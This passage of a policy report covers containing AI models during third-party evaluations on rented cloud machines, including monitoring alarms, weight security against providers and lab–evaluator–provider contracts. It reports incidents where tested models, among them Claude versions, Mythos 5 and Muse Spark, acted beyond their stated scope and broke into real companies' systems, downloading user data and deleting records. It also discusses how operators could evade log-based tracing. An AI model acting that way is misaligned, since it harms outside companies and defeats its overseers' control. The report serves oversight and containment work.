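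If the operator isn't trying to hide, a marker can be a random reference code. The search recovered every code the researchers planted in conversations and server responses. An operator who is hiding could destroy such a code by rewriting incoming text, so the researchers also tested markers based on meaning or structure, such as a caller's mood combined with the topic of the call.

| Setting, with five markers | Found when the operator does nothing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches among unmarked sessions |
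|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (four must match) | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations (three must match) | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises (four must match) | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible markers but not which ones the authority chose. This rewriting defeated most searches in conversations but also damaged the content. In a separate test with nine markers, rewritten messages lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

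The false matches limit what anyone can do with a result. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a 1.5 percent false-match rate means about 150 innocent matches. Requiring six of nine markers to match lowered the rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 innocent matches, but the search found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. The figure for hacking exercises is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

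A match on meaning alone therefore justifies investigating an account but not closing it. Chocron and colleagues want hosts to accept requests only from authorised bodies, record each request and review matches before acting. A match on a random code is much stronger evidence, and would usually be enough for a runaway test whose operator doesn't want to hide it.

The method doesn't work when the operator runs the model on its own or rented machines, because no outside host has the logs. That rules out stolen models and freely downloadable models run on a GPU cloud. OpenAI was both operator and host in July, so it would have had to search the logs of its own internal tests at an outsider's request. Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the gap between what a victim and a host can see, but they don't test their method on it.

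A legitimate evaluator can make itself easier to trace. The name of OpenAI's package server turned up in Hugging Face's evidence by accident and helped connect the two investigations. An evaluator could leave such a clue deliberately by naming its machines with a random code and telling the provider and the lab which test the code belongs to. The model would learn nothing from the code, but a victim who found it could pass it on to a provider.

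### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Serious incidents are so rare that most alerts from even a good alarm will be false. Suppose an alarm catches all six of Anthropic's affected runs but also goes off by mistake in one run per thousand. Over 141,006 runs, it would produce about 141 false alarms, and 4 percent of its alerts would be real. If it went off by mistake in one run per ten thousand, 30 percent of its alerts would be real.

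People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use too long. Still, the number of alerts can be manageable. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months from tens of millions of internal coding sessions. That is about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, but it could have missed serious cases.

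Two independent signals work better than one. Suppose a transcript monitor and an egress alarm each catch 80 percent of real incidents and each raise a false alarm in one run per thousand. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of them catches 96 percent of incidents, with about 280 false alarms over Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Both go off together for only 64 percent of incidents, but almost never by mistake. A sensible policy is to stop the single run when either signal appears and halt the whole test when both do. Egress to a real company's systems should halt the whole test by itself.

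Stopping one run is cheap. In the earlier example of 500 four-hour runs at $3 an hour, it wastes at most $12. Pausing all 50 machines for half an hour costs $75 if the provider keeps charging for them. Time is the tighter limit when the evaluator has 48 hours for a 40-hour test. Several half-hour pauses would still fit, but there wouldn't be time to restart the whole test, so the program that controls the runs should be able to resume them from where they stopped.

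Stopping runs can also distort the evaluation's results. An alarm is most likely to stop runs in which a model is persistent and inventive, and those may also be the runs that show its greatest abilities. If the evaluator counts stopped runs as failures, the model will look less capable than it is. It's better to report them separately and, if the alarm was false, run those tasks again.

Stopping a run too late can disrupt work far more than a false alarm. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Closer monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing used during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An egress alarm on a sandbox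 that should have no outbound traffic needs almost no resources by comparison, and its false alarms should be rare enough to investigate every one.

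## Keeping model weights safe from the provider

An evaluator who relies on a provider to stop a test that gets out of control also trusts that provider with everything on the machines. That may include the weights of an unreleased model and secret test questions, which are much less useful once a lab can train on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and rent out computers, so a lab's provider may also be its competitor.

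None of the incidents described so far involved a provider's staff copying a model. In a closer case from April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies working for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, these included Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never had access to any weights. We can't infer much from this case about how likely a cloud provider's staff are to steal a model, but it shows that labs need to consider risks from people other than their own employees.

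### Who at a provider could reach the weights

Encryption protects model weights well on disks and networks, as long as the customer keeps the key. Weights in the memory of a running machine are harder to protect because chips normally have to work on unencrypted numbers.

| Who | What they could reach | What normally stops them | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | The physical machine and its disks | Locked rooms, cameras, visit records, encrypted disks | Attacks on the memory of a running machine |
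| Engineer who maintains the hypervisor | The memory of virtual machines | Code review, a second person's approval, hosts that nobody can log in to | A harmful change that reviewers miss or approve |
| Support or operations staff | Copies of disks and the customer's settings | Narrow permissions, encryption keys that only the customer holds | Reading data whose keys the provider also holds |
| Staff who run a hosted model | Prompts and answers, including test questions | Access rules and limits on how long the operator keeps data | Reading whatever the operator keeps |
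| Senior executive | Little directly, but can give orders to everyone above | Contracts, the law, reputation, the chance that somebody talks | A secret operation with the supervisors' help |

Most of these limits are designed to stop one dishonest employee. They are less useful when the person who checks the visit records takes orders from the person behind the theft.

The customer can add limits of its own. The commentary on Anthropic's risk assessment lists ten, including two-person approval for access to weights, fresh logins every hour for powerful cloud accounts, and a cap on outbound bandwidth. (Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten from the public version.)

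The bandwidth cap works because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the customer capped the whole account at 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, and a thief could take less than a fifth of the model during a 40-hour test. But the provider runs the network, so it can get around the cap, and someone with physical access to the machine may not need the network.

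### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In 2025, this risk led to an argument about whether Anthropic was keeping one of its main safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. A security gap could therefore have had serious consequences for the company.

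Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for some models. Under the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it had to consider included "corporate espionage teams".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably in violation. His argument had five premises:

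1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams.
2. That promise covered teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, but "insiders" meant people at Anthropic. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop novel attacks, but a provider's team wouldn't need a novel attack.
3. Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to the three companies. Habryka inferred this from the long list of cloud regions where customers could use Claude.
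4. With a senior executive's support, a provider's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to one of those machines and hide the visit.
5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He gave a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, but he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

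Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope, because the May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. He counted as an insider anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company. He added that he was mainly worried about terrorists getting hold of models at that level of ability, and that a theft by a cloud provider wouldn't add much to that risk.

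The definition affects how many people the policy leaves out. Version 2.2 defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had "persistent access" to the systems that handle the weights or could ask for temporary access. Habryka estimated that this definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included providers' staff, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

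Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic's published explanation of the May 2025 change refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which would be an odd way to describe a group that included the staff of three other companies. Readers of the policy had no way to know that Anthropic was using Karnofsky's definition, although it is common in the security field.

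The disagreement about the word mattered less than it first seemed. Karnofsky later said that he did count a partner's employees as attackers the policy covered if they could physically reach a machine but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. That leaves premise 5, a factual question that outsiders can't settle. They can't see the protections, and Anthropic has good reasons not to publish them.

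### What the current policy covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

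Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, doesn't define "insider" and has no rule about cloud providers' staff. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry take "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights". A secret operation backed by a provider's executive wouldn't be opportunistic, so this recommendation covers less than the old promise did.

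Anthropic's recommendations are much stricter for models that could automate AI research. A developer of such models should be able to show that even insiders with "maximal levels of access", from employees and contractors up to the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also recommends defending against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by one wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. By that standard, until such a regime exists, a lab should assume that a provider with its own AI business might steal its weights.

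Anthropic's risk assessment still contains the old ambiguity. According to the commentary, the August 2026 edition still lists corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 protects against, but excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which keeps a machine's owner from reading the data on it, is the main technical answer to this problem. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how a lab could use it to run a model:

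1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted copy on the rented machine. It keeps the key on a separate computer called a keyserver.
2. When the machine starts, a security chip measures each piece of software as it loads. It combines the measurements into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash. This is called an attestation.
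4. The keyserver checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. It also confirms that the debugging features, which could expose the contents of memory, are off. If everything matches, it releases the key.
5. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights inside encrypted memory, which the hardware keeps separate from other software on the machine.
6. The loader sends the weights to the AI chip, runs the model and encrypts the answers before they leave.

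The loader is small so that people can check it. Most of the other software that serves the model changes often, and in this design it never handles unencrypted weights. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure server has signed.

Anthropic described this as early research. In June 2025, not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and the methods for sharing encrypted memory with them weren't well established. Until that changed, Anthropic planned to rely on its providers to protect the physical data centre and the hypervisor. This reliance supports part of Habryka's fifth premise, since Anthropic was depending on the companies whose staff he was worried about, but it doesn't show that those companies' controls were weak.

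The keyserver could be especially useful for outside evaluations, where the evaluator may want to hide its questions from the lab and the lab may want to hide its weights from the evaluator. Each could run a keyserver that releases its key only to a program both have inspected. Anthropic is exploring designs in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. Such an arrangement might have let the ARC Prize Foundation test Claude Fable 5 without exposing the foundation's private questions.

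Confidential computing doesn't help contain the model. The attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe or what the model does with it. A model running in encrypted memory can use an open internet connection as easily as one running in unencrypted memory.

### What providers offer, and what can go wrong

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. By 2026, Azure and Google Cloud both rented virtual machines that combined the H100 with processors that encrypt their memory. Both started with one H100 per machine, which is enough for a small model. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need at least 13. The chips would also have to encrypt the data they send each other. Nvidia added this encryption in its next generation, Blackwell, and says it hardly slows the chips.

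AWS relies mainly on its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. AWS designed it so that its staff have no way to log in and read a customer's memory. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Customers can also use attestations from AWS to control the release of keys. These measures protect well against an ordinary employee, even one standing next to the machine. But the customer has to trust AWS to have built the system as described, because AWS makes both the hardware and the attestations.

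The slowdown is usually small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that most typical requests to a language model ran less than 7 percent slower on the H100. Large models slowed by almost nothing, because most of the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. A 7 percent slowdown would add about three hours to a 40-hour test. Setting up the keyserver and getting people to approve the software would probably take longer, so an evaluator should do both before the model arrives.

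Physical attacks are the most serious known weakness. Researchers have found many flaws in confidential computing, and chip makers have fixed some of them with updates. But in October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that needs physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They used it to extract secret keys from up-to-date machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. Someone with those keys can forge attestations, and the researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential mode. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such physical attacks.

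The provider always has physical access to the machines, which is a problem for a customer worried about its provider. Confidential computing makes it much harder for a curious engineer, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, to steal the weights. It is weaker against the attacker in Habryka's argument, a skilled team with managers who will cover for it and time alone with the machine. Against that team, the customer still depends on cameras, honest records and the provider's fear of getting caught.

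Smaller providers tend to offer separation. Lambda's dedicated clusters and revocable credentials, for example, keep out other customers and Lambda's remote staff, but they don't encrypt memory to protect it from somebody in the building. GPU clouds rent many of the same Nvidia chips as the hyperscalers, so the hardware may have a confidential mode that the provider hasn't turned on. The customer should ask whether it can use that mode across a whole group of chips, and whether its own keyserver can check the attestations. If not, it should assume that the provider could read the weights.

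A bare machine runs without the provider's hypervisor, which removes one way to reach the weights but makes physical security more important. Anthropic (2026) added goals for data-centre security to its safety roadmap in October because it was building its own data centres and using more bare machines. It had also built prototypes of highly isolated research environments, but it used them mainly to measure how much the isolation reduced productivity and didn't concentrate on physical protections to match.

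For many evaluations, black-box access is the best protection, because it keeps the weights off the evaluator's machines. When a test does need the weights, the lab can limit the exposure by sending them to one site, for one test, and deleting them afterwards. A 40-hour test at one site gives a thief far less opportunity than a public model, which may sit in dozens of data centres for months. The lab should still be careful, because a version without refusals would be more useful to a thief than the public one.

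### Checking a test without reading it

The more thoroughly a customer hides its work from the provider, the less the provider can check. An honest evaluator with a dangerous model gets the same protection as a criminal with a stolen one. If the provider suspects something is wrong, it can't look inside the machine, even in an emergency.

Encrypting memory only slightly limits how a provider can help with containment. Providers don't normally read their customers' memory, and they still have their usual telemetry and can switch machines off. An alarm on Irregular's open connection would have worked just as well with encrypted memory.

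These protections hinder investigations more. After an incident, responders may want a copy of a machine's memory, but the customer will have turned off the debugging features that could provide one. The evaluator therefore has to encrypt its transcripts and other records with its own key and send them out of the machine during the run.

Several kinds of check are compatible with secrecy:

| Check | What the provider learns | What it can't establish | Main weakness |
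|---|---|---|---|
| Metering from outside | Hours, power, traffic volume and new machines | Which model ran, or why | Different kinds of work can look alike |
| Attestation | Approved software started on this machine | What the software did afterwards | Somebody has to inspect the software first |
| Signed report of what ran | Which test and which weights ran, when, and how many times | Whether the model behaved well | The report may leave out work done on other machines |
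| Limits inside the loader | The loader enforces a rule, such as a bandwidth cap | Whether the rule was strict enough | A flaw in the loader removes the limit |
| Independent inspector | A trusted outsider has examined the test | The details, which stay with the inspector | Slow, and both sides have to trust the same person |

Metering and signed reports work best together. In the earlier example of 500 four-hour runs on 50 machines, the loader could produce a signed report stating that test 41 ran approved software on one particular set of weights, 500 times, between Monday at 09:00 and Wednesday at 01:00. The provider would learn nothing about the questions or answers, but it could compare the report with its own meter, which should show about 2,000 machine-hours. If the meter showed 2,300, the customer would have to explain the extra 300. A false report would have to match the meter, which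 the customer doesn't control.

Signed reports are also more reliable as evidence for the provider than as protection against it, because the known physical attacks require handling the server, which a remote customer can't do. But a dishonest customer could forge reports with a key extracted from a similar machine it owned, so the provider should accept only reports signed by the specific machines it rented out.

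Anthropic has already built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. Anthropic built the prototype to protect its own models from tampering. A provider would need a version it could verify without trusting Anthropic, and the two companies would have to agree on what the report contained.

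The loader could enforce rules as well as report on them. Anthropic has suggested that the loader might limit how much data leaves the server, or refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier. The signature rule wouldn't suit a test that removes the safeguards, but the data limit would. Since the limit would be part of the approved software, changing it would change the software's hash, and the keyserver would not release the key the next time the machine started.

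## Writing the agreement between lab, evaluator and provider

A data limit in the loader is only useful if somebody has decided what it should be and who may change it. Decisions like these belong in a written agreement, but most outside tests involve at least three organisations, and each of the usual contracts is between only two of them.

### Who has a contract with whom

When a lab tests its own model on rented machines, the only contract is with the provider, and it may not give anyone else the right to be told if the model escapes. Some labs are also dividing up the provider's job. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips directly and has others run the buildings that house them. An emergency plan then has to cover both the chips' owner and the building's operator.

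An outside evaluator often works through the lab's interface, under an agreement with the lab but none with the cloud provider whose machines run the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what the company offers such evaluators and what it wants from them. OpenAI has let the evaluators METR and Apollo Research read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. It asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run a baseline with Codex, its coding agent, and to report the tools, budget and checks for cheating. These terms help make the results valid, but they don't make anyone responsible for containing the model.

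Some evaluators host the test environment themselves. Irregular did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. The lab can still refuse the model's requests, but it normally has no contract with the evaluator's provider and can't tell that provider to disconnect a sandbox. The situation is similar when a government institute such as AISI tests a lab's model on machines the institute rents.

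| Arrangement | Contracts normally in place | Missing link | What nobody may have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab tests its own model | Lab and provider | Anyone outside | Who else hears about an escape |
| Evaluator uses the lab's interface | Lab and evaluator; lab and provider | Evaluator and the lab's provider | Whether the provider will act on a call from the evaluator |
| Evaluator hosts the test | Lab and evaluator; evaluator and provider | Lab and the evaluator's provider | Who can disconnect the sandbox if the evaluator doesn't answer |
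| Government institute hosts the test | Institute and lab; institute and provider | Lab and the institute's provider | The same, and who compensates outsiders for damage |

The three parties could attach the same one-page schedule to their existing contracts rather than negotiate one long contract. The schedule would list the machines, the permitted connections, the hours, the phone numbers, and who checks the test and who may stop it.

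A hyperscaler has little reason to negotiate even one page with an evaluator whose test costs $6,000. The lab has far more influence. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A customer of that size could ask its provider to accept the schedule from any evaluator the lab names. This would help even when the evaluator has its own account, as long as the lab is a customer of the same provider.

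### What an unassigned duty cost Anthropic and Irregular

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the internet connection in Irregular's tests, and this led to more incidents than Anthropic first thought. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its July review had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This brought the total to seven affected runs, all in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

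After an incident, the companies also had to work out who was at fault. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model made unauthorised changes to another company's internal systems during a test. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the sandbox, while Irregular described it as the issue Anthropic had already disclosed. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That helps get the fixes made, but it doesn't settle who should check next time.

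Anthropic and Irregular still describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should look, while Anthropic says none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts may be accurate, because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to commit to rules under which the network configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". That sentence doesn't name anyone to do it. The rules are addressed to evaluators, so the evaluator presumably checks its own work, and the lab could again assume that all is well. A clause like this would have assigned the duty:

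> The Evaluator will set up the test machines so that they can connect only to the destinations in Schedule A. In the 24 hours before each evaluation, and after any change to the network, the Lab employee named in Schedule B will try to reach three other destinations from inside a test machine. The Evaluator will not start the evaluation until that employee has confirmed to both companies in writing that every attempt failed. The Lab will not tell the model anything about its network access that contradicts Schedule A.

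One company builds the boundary and the other tests it, and the evaluation doesn't start until someone sends the confirmation. The last sentence is there because Anthropic's prompt included a claim about a network that Irregular had configured.

Evaluators could reasonably object that this lets the lab into an environment that is supposed to be independent and may contain secret tasks. The lab's employee could instead use an empty machine with the same network settings. Irregular gives 48 to 72 hours for a typical evaluation, which leaves little time to wait, so the two companies should automate the check and name a deputy.

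The clause would have caught Irregular's open connection, but a test that uses shared services, as OpenAI's did, needs a longer check and a Schedule A that lists everything those services can reach.

### Other clauses worth having

The wording below is a starting point for lawyers, who will have to fit it to the law that governs the contract.

| Subject | Wording to start from |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model may act only on the systems in Schedule A. The Lab will put the same list in the model's instructions. |
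| Stopping | Any party may stop a run at once, without permission and without owing the others anything for lost results. The Lab and the Evaluator must both agree to restart it. |
| Notice | A party that suspects contact with an outside system will phone the others within one hour. The Evaluator will warn the outsider within 24 hours, including at weekends. |
| Records | Each party will keep its records of the test for 24 months and give them to an agreed investigator on request. |
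| Liability | The Lab will compensate outsiders. It may recover the cost, up to an agreed cap, from a party that failed in a duty listed here. |
| Good faith | The Provider will not close the account or sue over permitted activity, or over an escape that the Evaluator stopped and reported on time. |

A written scope helps with some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by leaving the stated scope. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The scope clause therefore mainly helps people, by defining what counts as a violation so that the monitoring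 staff and the provider don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

The affected runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to have intervened. But stopping a run uses up time the evaluator may not have, and an evaluator that depends on the lab's goodwill could hesitate to spoil a test shortly before a release. The contract should therefore extend the deadline automatically and pay the evaluator for stopped runs. The model also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, so the evaluator should give every task an exit that ends the run and alerts a person.

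An evaluator could also let outsiders review its riskiest plans. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a body that could advise METR and criticise it publicly but could not bind it. A contract could give such a committee the power to postpone a test.

The notice clause should also cover the evaluator's other customers. The same fault at Irregular affected several labs, and Meta learned about its own case from Irregular. Confidentiality agreements could slow such warnings, so each lab should agree in advance that the evaluator may tell its other customers about a fault in a shared environment without naming the lab. Once everyone at risk has been warned, it is reasonable to delay public disclosure briefly so that the labs concerned can comment, as Irregular did with its report.

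Seven months is also longer than some providers keep their records. Lambda, for example, keeps audit events for six months, so its records might no longer have covered the January incident when Anthropic found it. Nobody can predict when an old incident will come to light, so a period of 24 months is reasonable even if it may look excessive.

The parties should also decide beforehand what an investigator may see. Irregular wants a framework for sharing transcripts set up ahead of time. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a useful model. It runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI's outside investigators had only six days and a narrower agreement.

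Liability is the hardest clause to get right. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records belonging to a real company. Irregular has about 45 employees and raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. If the contract made an evaluator of that size pay for all the damage, one serious incident could bankrupt it, and the victims might still not recover all their losses. The evaluator would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident. But if it never had to pay, it would have less reason to be careful.

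Making the lab pay first puts the cost on the company that chose to test the model without its safeguards and can best afford the damage. The contract should cap the evaluator's liability at an amount the evaluator can insure. The provider should pay only if it failed to do something it had promised, such as applying a network rule. Otherwise it will refuse to sign. A victim can still sue any of the companies, since the victim never agreed to the contract.

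### Protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers offer independent researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action if they followed agreed rules for testing and reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep malicious users from posing as researchers, developers could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve the accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

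The definition of good faith is adapted from the US Department of Justice's and covers other unwanted behaviour as well as security flaws. It requires the tester to work in a way designed to avoid harm and to use the findings mainly to improve safety.

Some developers had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or an appeal. Much of the evidence for a wider chilling effect came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it's hard to say how many tests the fear of suspension has prevented. But the idea has support beyond that group. Princeton CITP reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted stronger legal and technical protections for outside evaluators.

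Longpre and colleagues designed their proposal for public models and the companies that develop them, not for secret tests on rented machines. The legal part is easy to apply to a cloud provider, because the provider already knows from the schedule who is testing and what they may do. The technical part is harder to apply, because a promise never to suspend the test account would have the same drawback as exempting it from the provider's alarm.

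A better promise would let the provider disconnect the test machines but require it to keep the disks and leave the evaluator's own logins working. The provider would have to restore the connection within, say, two hours of a call from both the lab and the evaluator.

The agreement should protect evaluators who report an escape, because an evaluator that expects to lose its account for reporting one has a reason not to look. The protection should depend on having done the network check, stopped the run and met the deadlines, so that a careless evaluator can't rely on it.

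The lab should also promise not to end the evaluator's access because of an unfavourable finding, though it may ask the evaluator to withhold details that would help an attacker.

### The SpaceX lease and the right to "reclaim the compute"

A provider's power over a lab can go far beyond suspending a test account. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns xAI, which built the data centre to train Grok, a competitor to Claude. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, xAI had more computing capacity than Grok's users needed, while Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an 80-fold rate.

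Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then added a condition in public. He wrote that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) points out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release contained no such condition and that it's unclear whether the contract does. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX concluded it didn't have to publish the agreements and argued this to the US financial regulator. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the contract includes the condition.

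The length of the lease has been almost as confusing:

| Date (2026) | Who described it | Latest end | Earliest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month | 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | None given; "possible" that it lasts years | 180 days, with 90 days' notice "thereafter" in Reuters' report |
| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | May 2029 | Three months, then 90 days' notice |
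| 26 October | Anthropic, in its own prospectus | During 2029, for up to $120.5 billion | No notice until January and March 2027, then 90 days |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the value of the full term, and The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated Musk's posts as contradicting it. The two accounts mostly agree if the filings gave the longest possible term and Musk gave the shortest. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, but Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, read literally, adds the notice after the 180 days, for a total of about 270. A safety plan should use the shortest term that the contract permits. Under the October terms, SpaceX could take back the first part of the capacity as early as spring 2027.

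These terms make the disputed condition less important than it sounds. Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without showing that anyone was harmed. It told the regulator that it could do so "without adverse contractual consequences" and could easily find other uses for the chips. A right to reclaim the computers over harm would add only an exit during the fixed periods and possibly an exit without notice, which is the more dangerous of the two.

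### Who judges harm, and how much notice is enough

Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what harms humanity, and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's past statements don't clarify the standard. In February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" over alleged bias against several groups. By the end of July the public knew that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, and by October SpaceX had since enlarged the deal. Presumably SpaceX didn't consider those break-ins harm to humanity, but a contract should define such harm so that the lab doesn't have to guess.

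Gene Munster, an investor who told Roytburg that the deal had an 80 percent chance of surviving two years, was less concerned with the wording than with "who's running the provision". The parties can make the wording do more of the work by separating two decisions:

1. The provider's security staff may immediately disconnect machines that are attacking outsiders or sending out data against the schedule. They need only show the traffic.
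2. Any wider withdrawal for safety reasons needs a finding by an independent panel. The lab and the provider each choose one member, and those two choose a third. The panel has 72 hours to decide, and nobody from the provider's own AI business takes part.

The first decision doesn't need a panel, because a panel would be too slow for an attack in progress. It would also have trouble judging a claim as broad as harm to humanity, so the contract should give it narrower questions, such as whether the lab has lost control of a model or refused to stop a test after an escape.

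How much notice a lab needs depends on what it has to shut down. In the earlier test, with 50 machines and four-hour runs, the current runs can finish within four hours. If each machine has 200 gigabytes of records and disk contents to save, copying all 10,000 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes a little over two hours. One day's notice is therefore enough to shut down that test in an orderly way, and three days would let the evaluator finish all 40 hours of it. In an emergency, the provider can cut the network without notice but should leave the disks intact.

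Ninety days is also plenty of time to shut down a data centre safely, but probably too little to replace one. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic's share was about 325,000 chips. A lab that suddenly lost that much capacity would have to choose between serving customers, training new models and testing them, and testing brings in no money. The lab should therefore keep its monitoring, and enough computing power to finish its safety tests, with a second provider.

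Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp" but also said that SpaceX might need the computers back if capacity became very tight. The contract should define the off-ramp as a schedule, with the lab returning a fixed share of the machines each week. If the provider cuts off a machine without warning, the lab can't delete its model weights, which are left on a competitor's machine. The provider should promise not to restart or reuse a machine until the lab has erased it. A lab that uses confidential computing has some extra protection, because it can stop its keyserver from releasing the key again.

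### Providers that are also labs, investors or both

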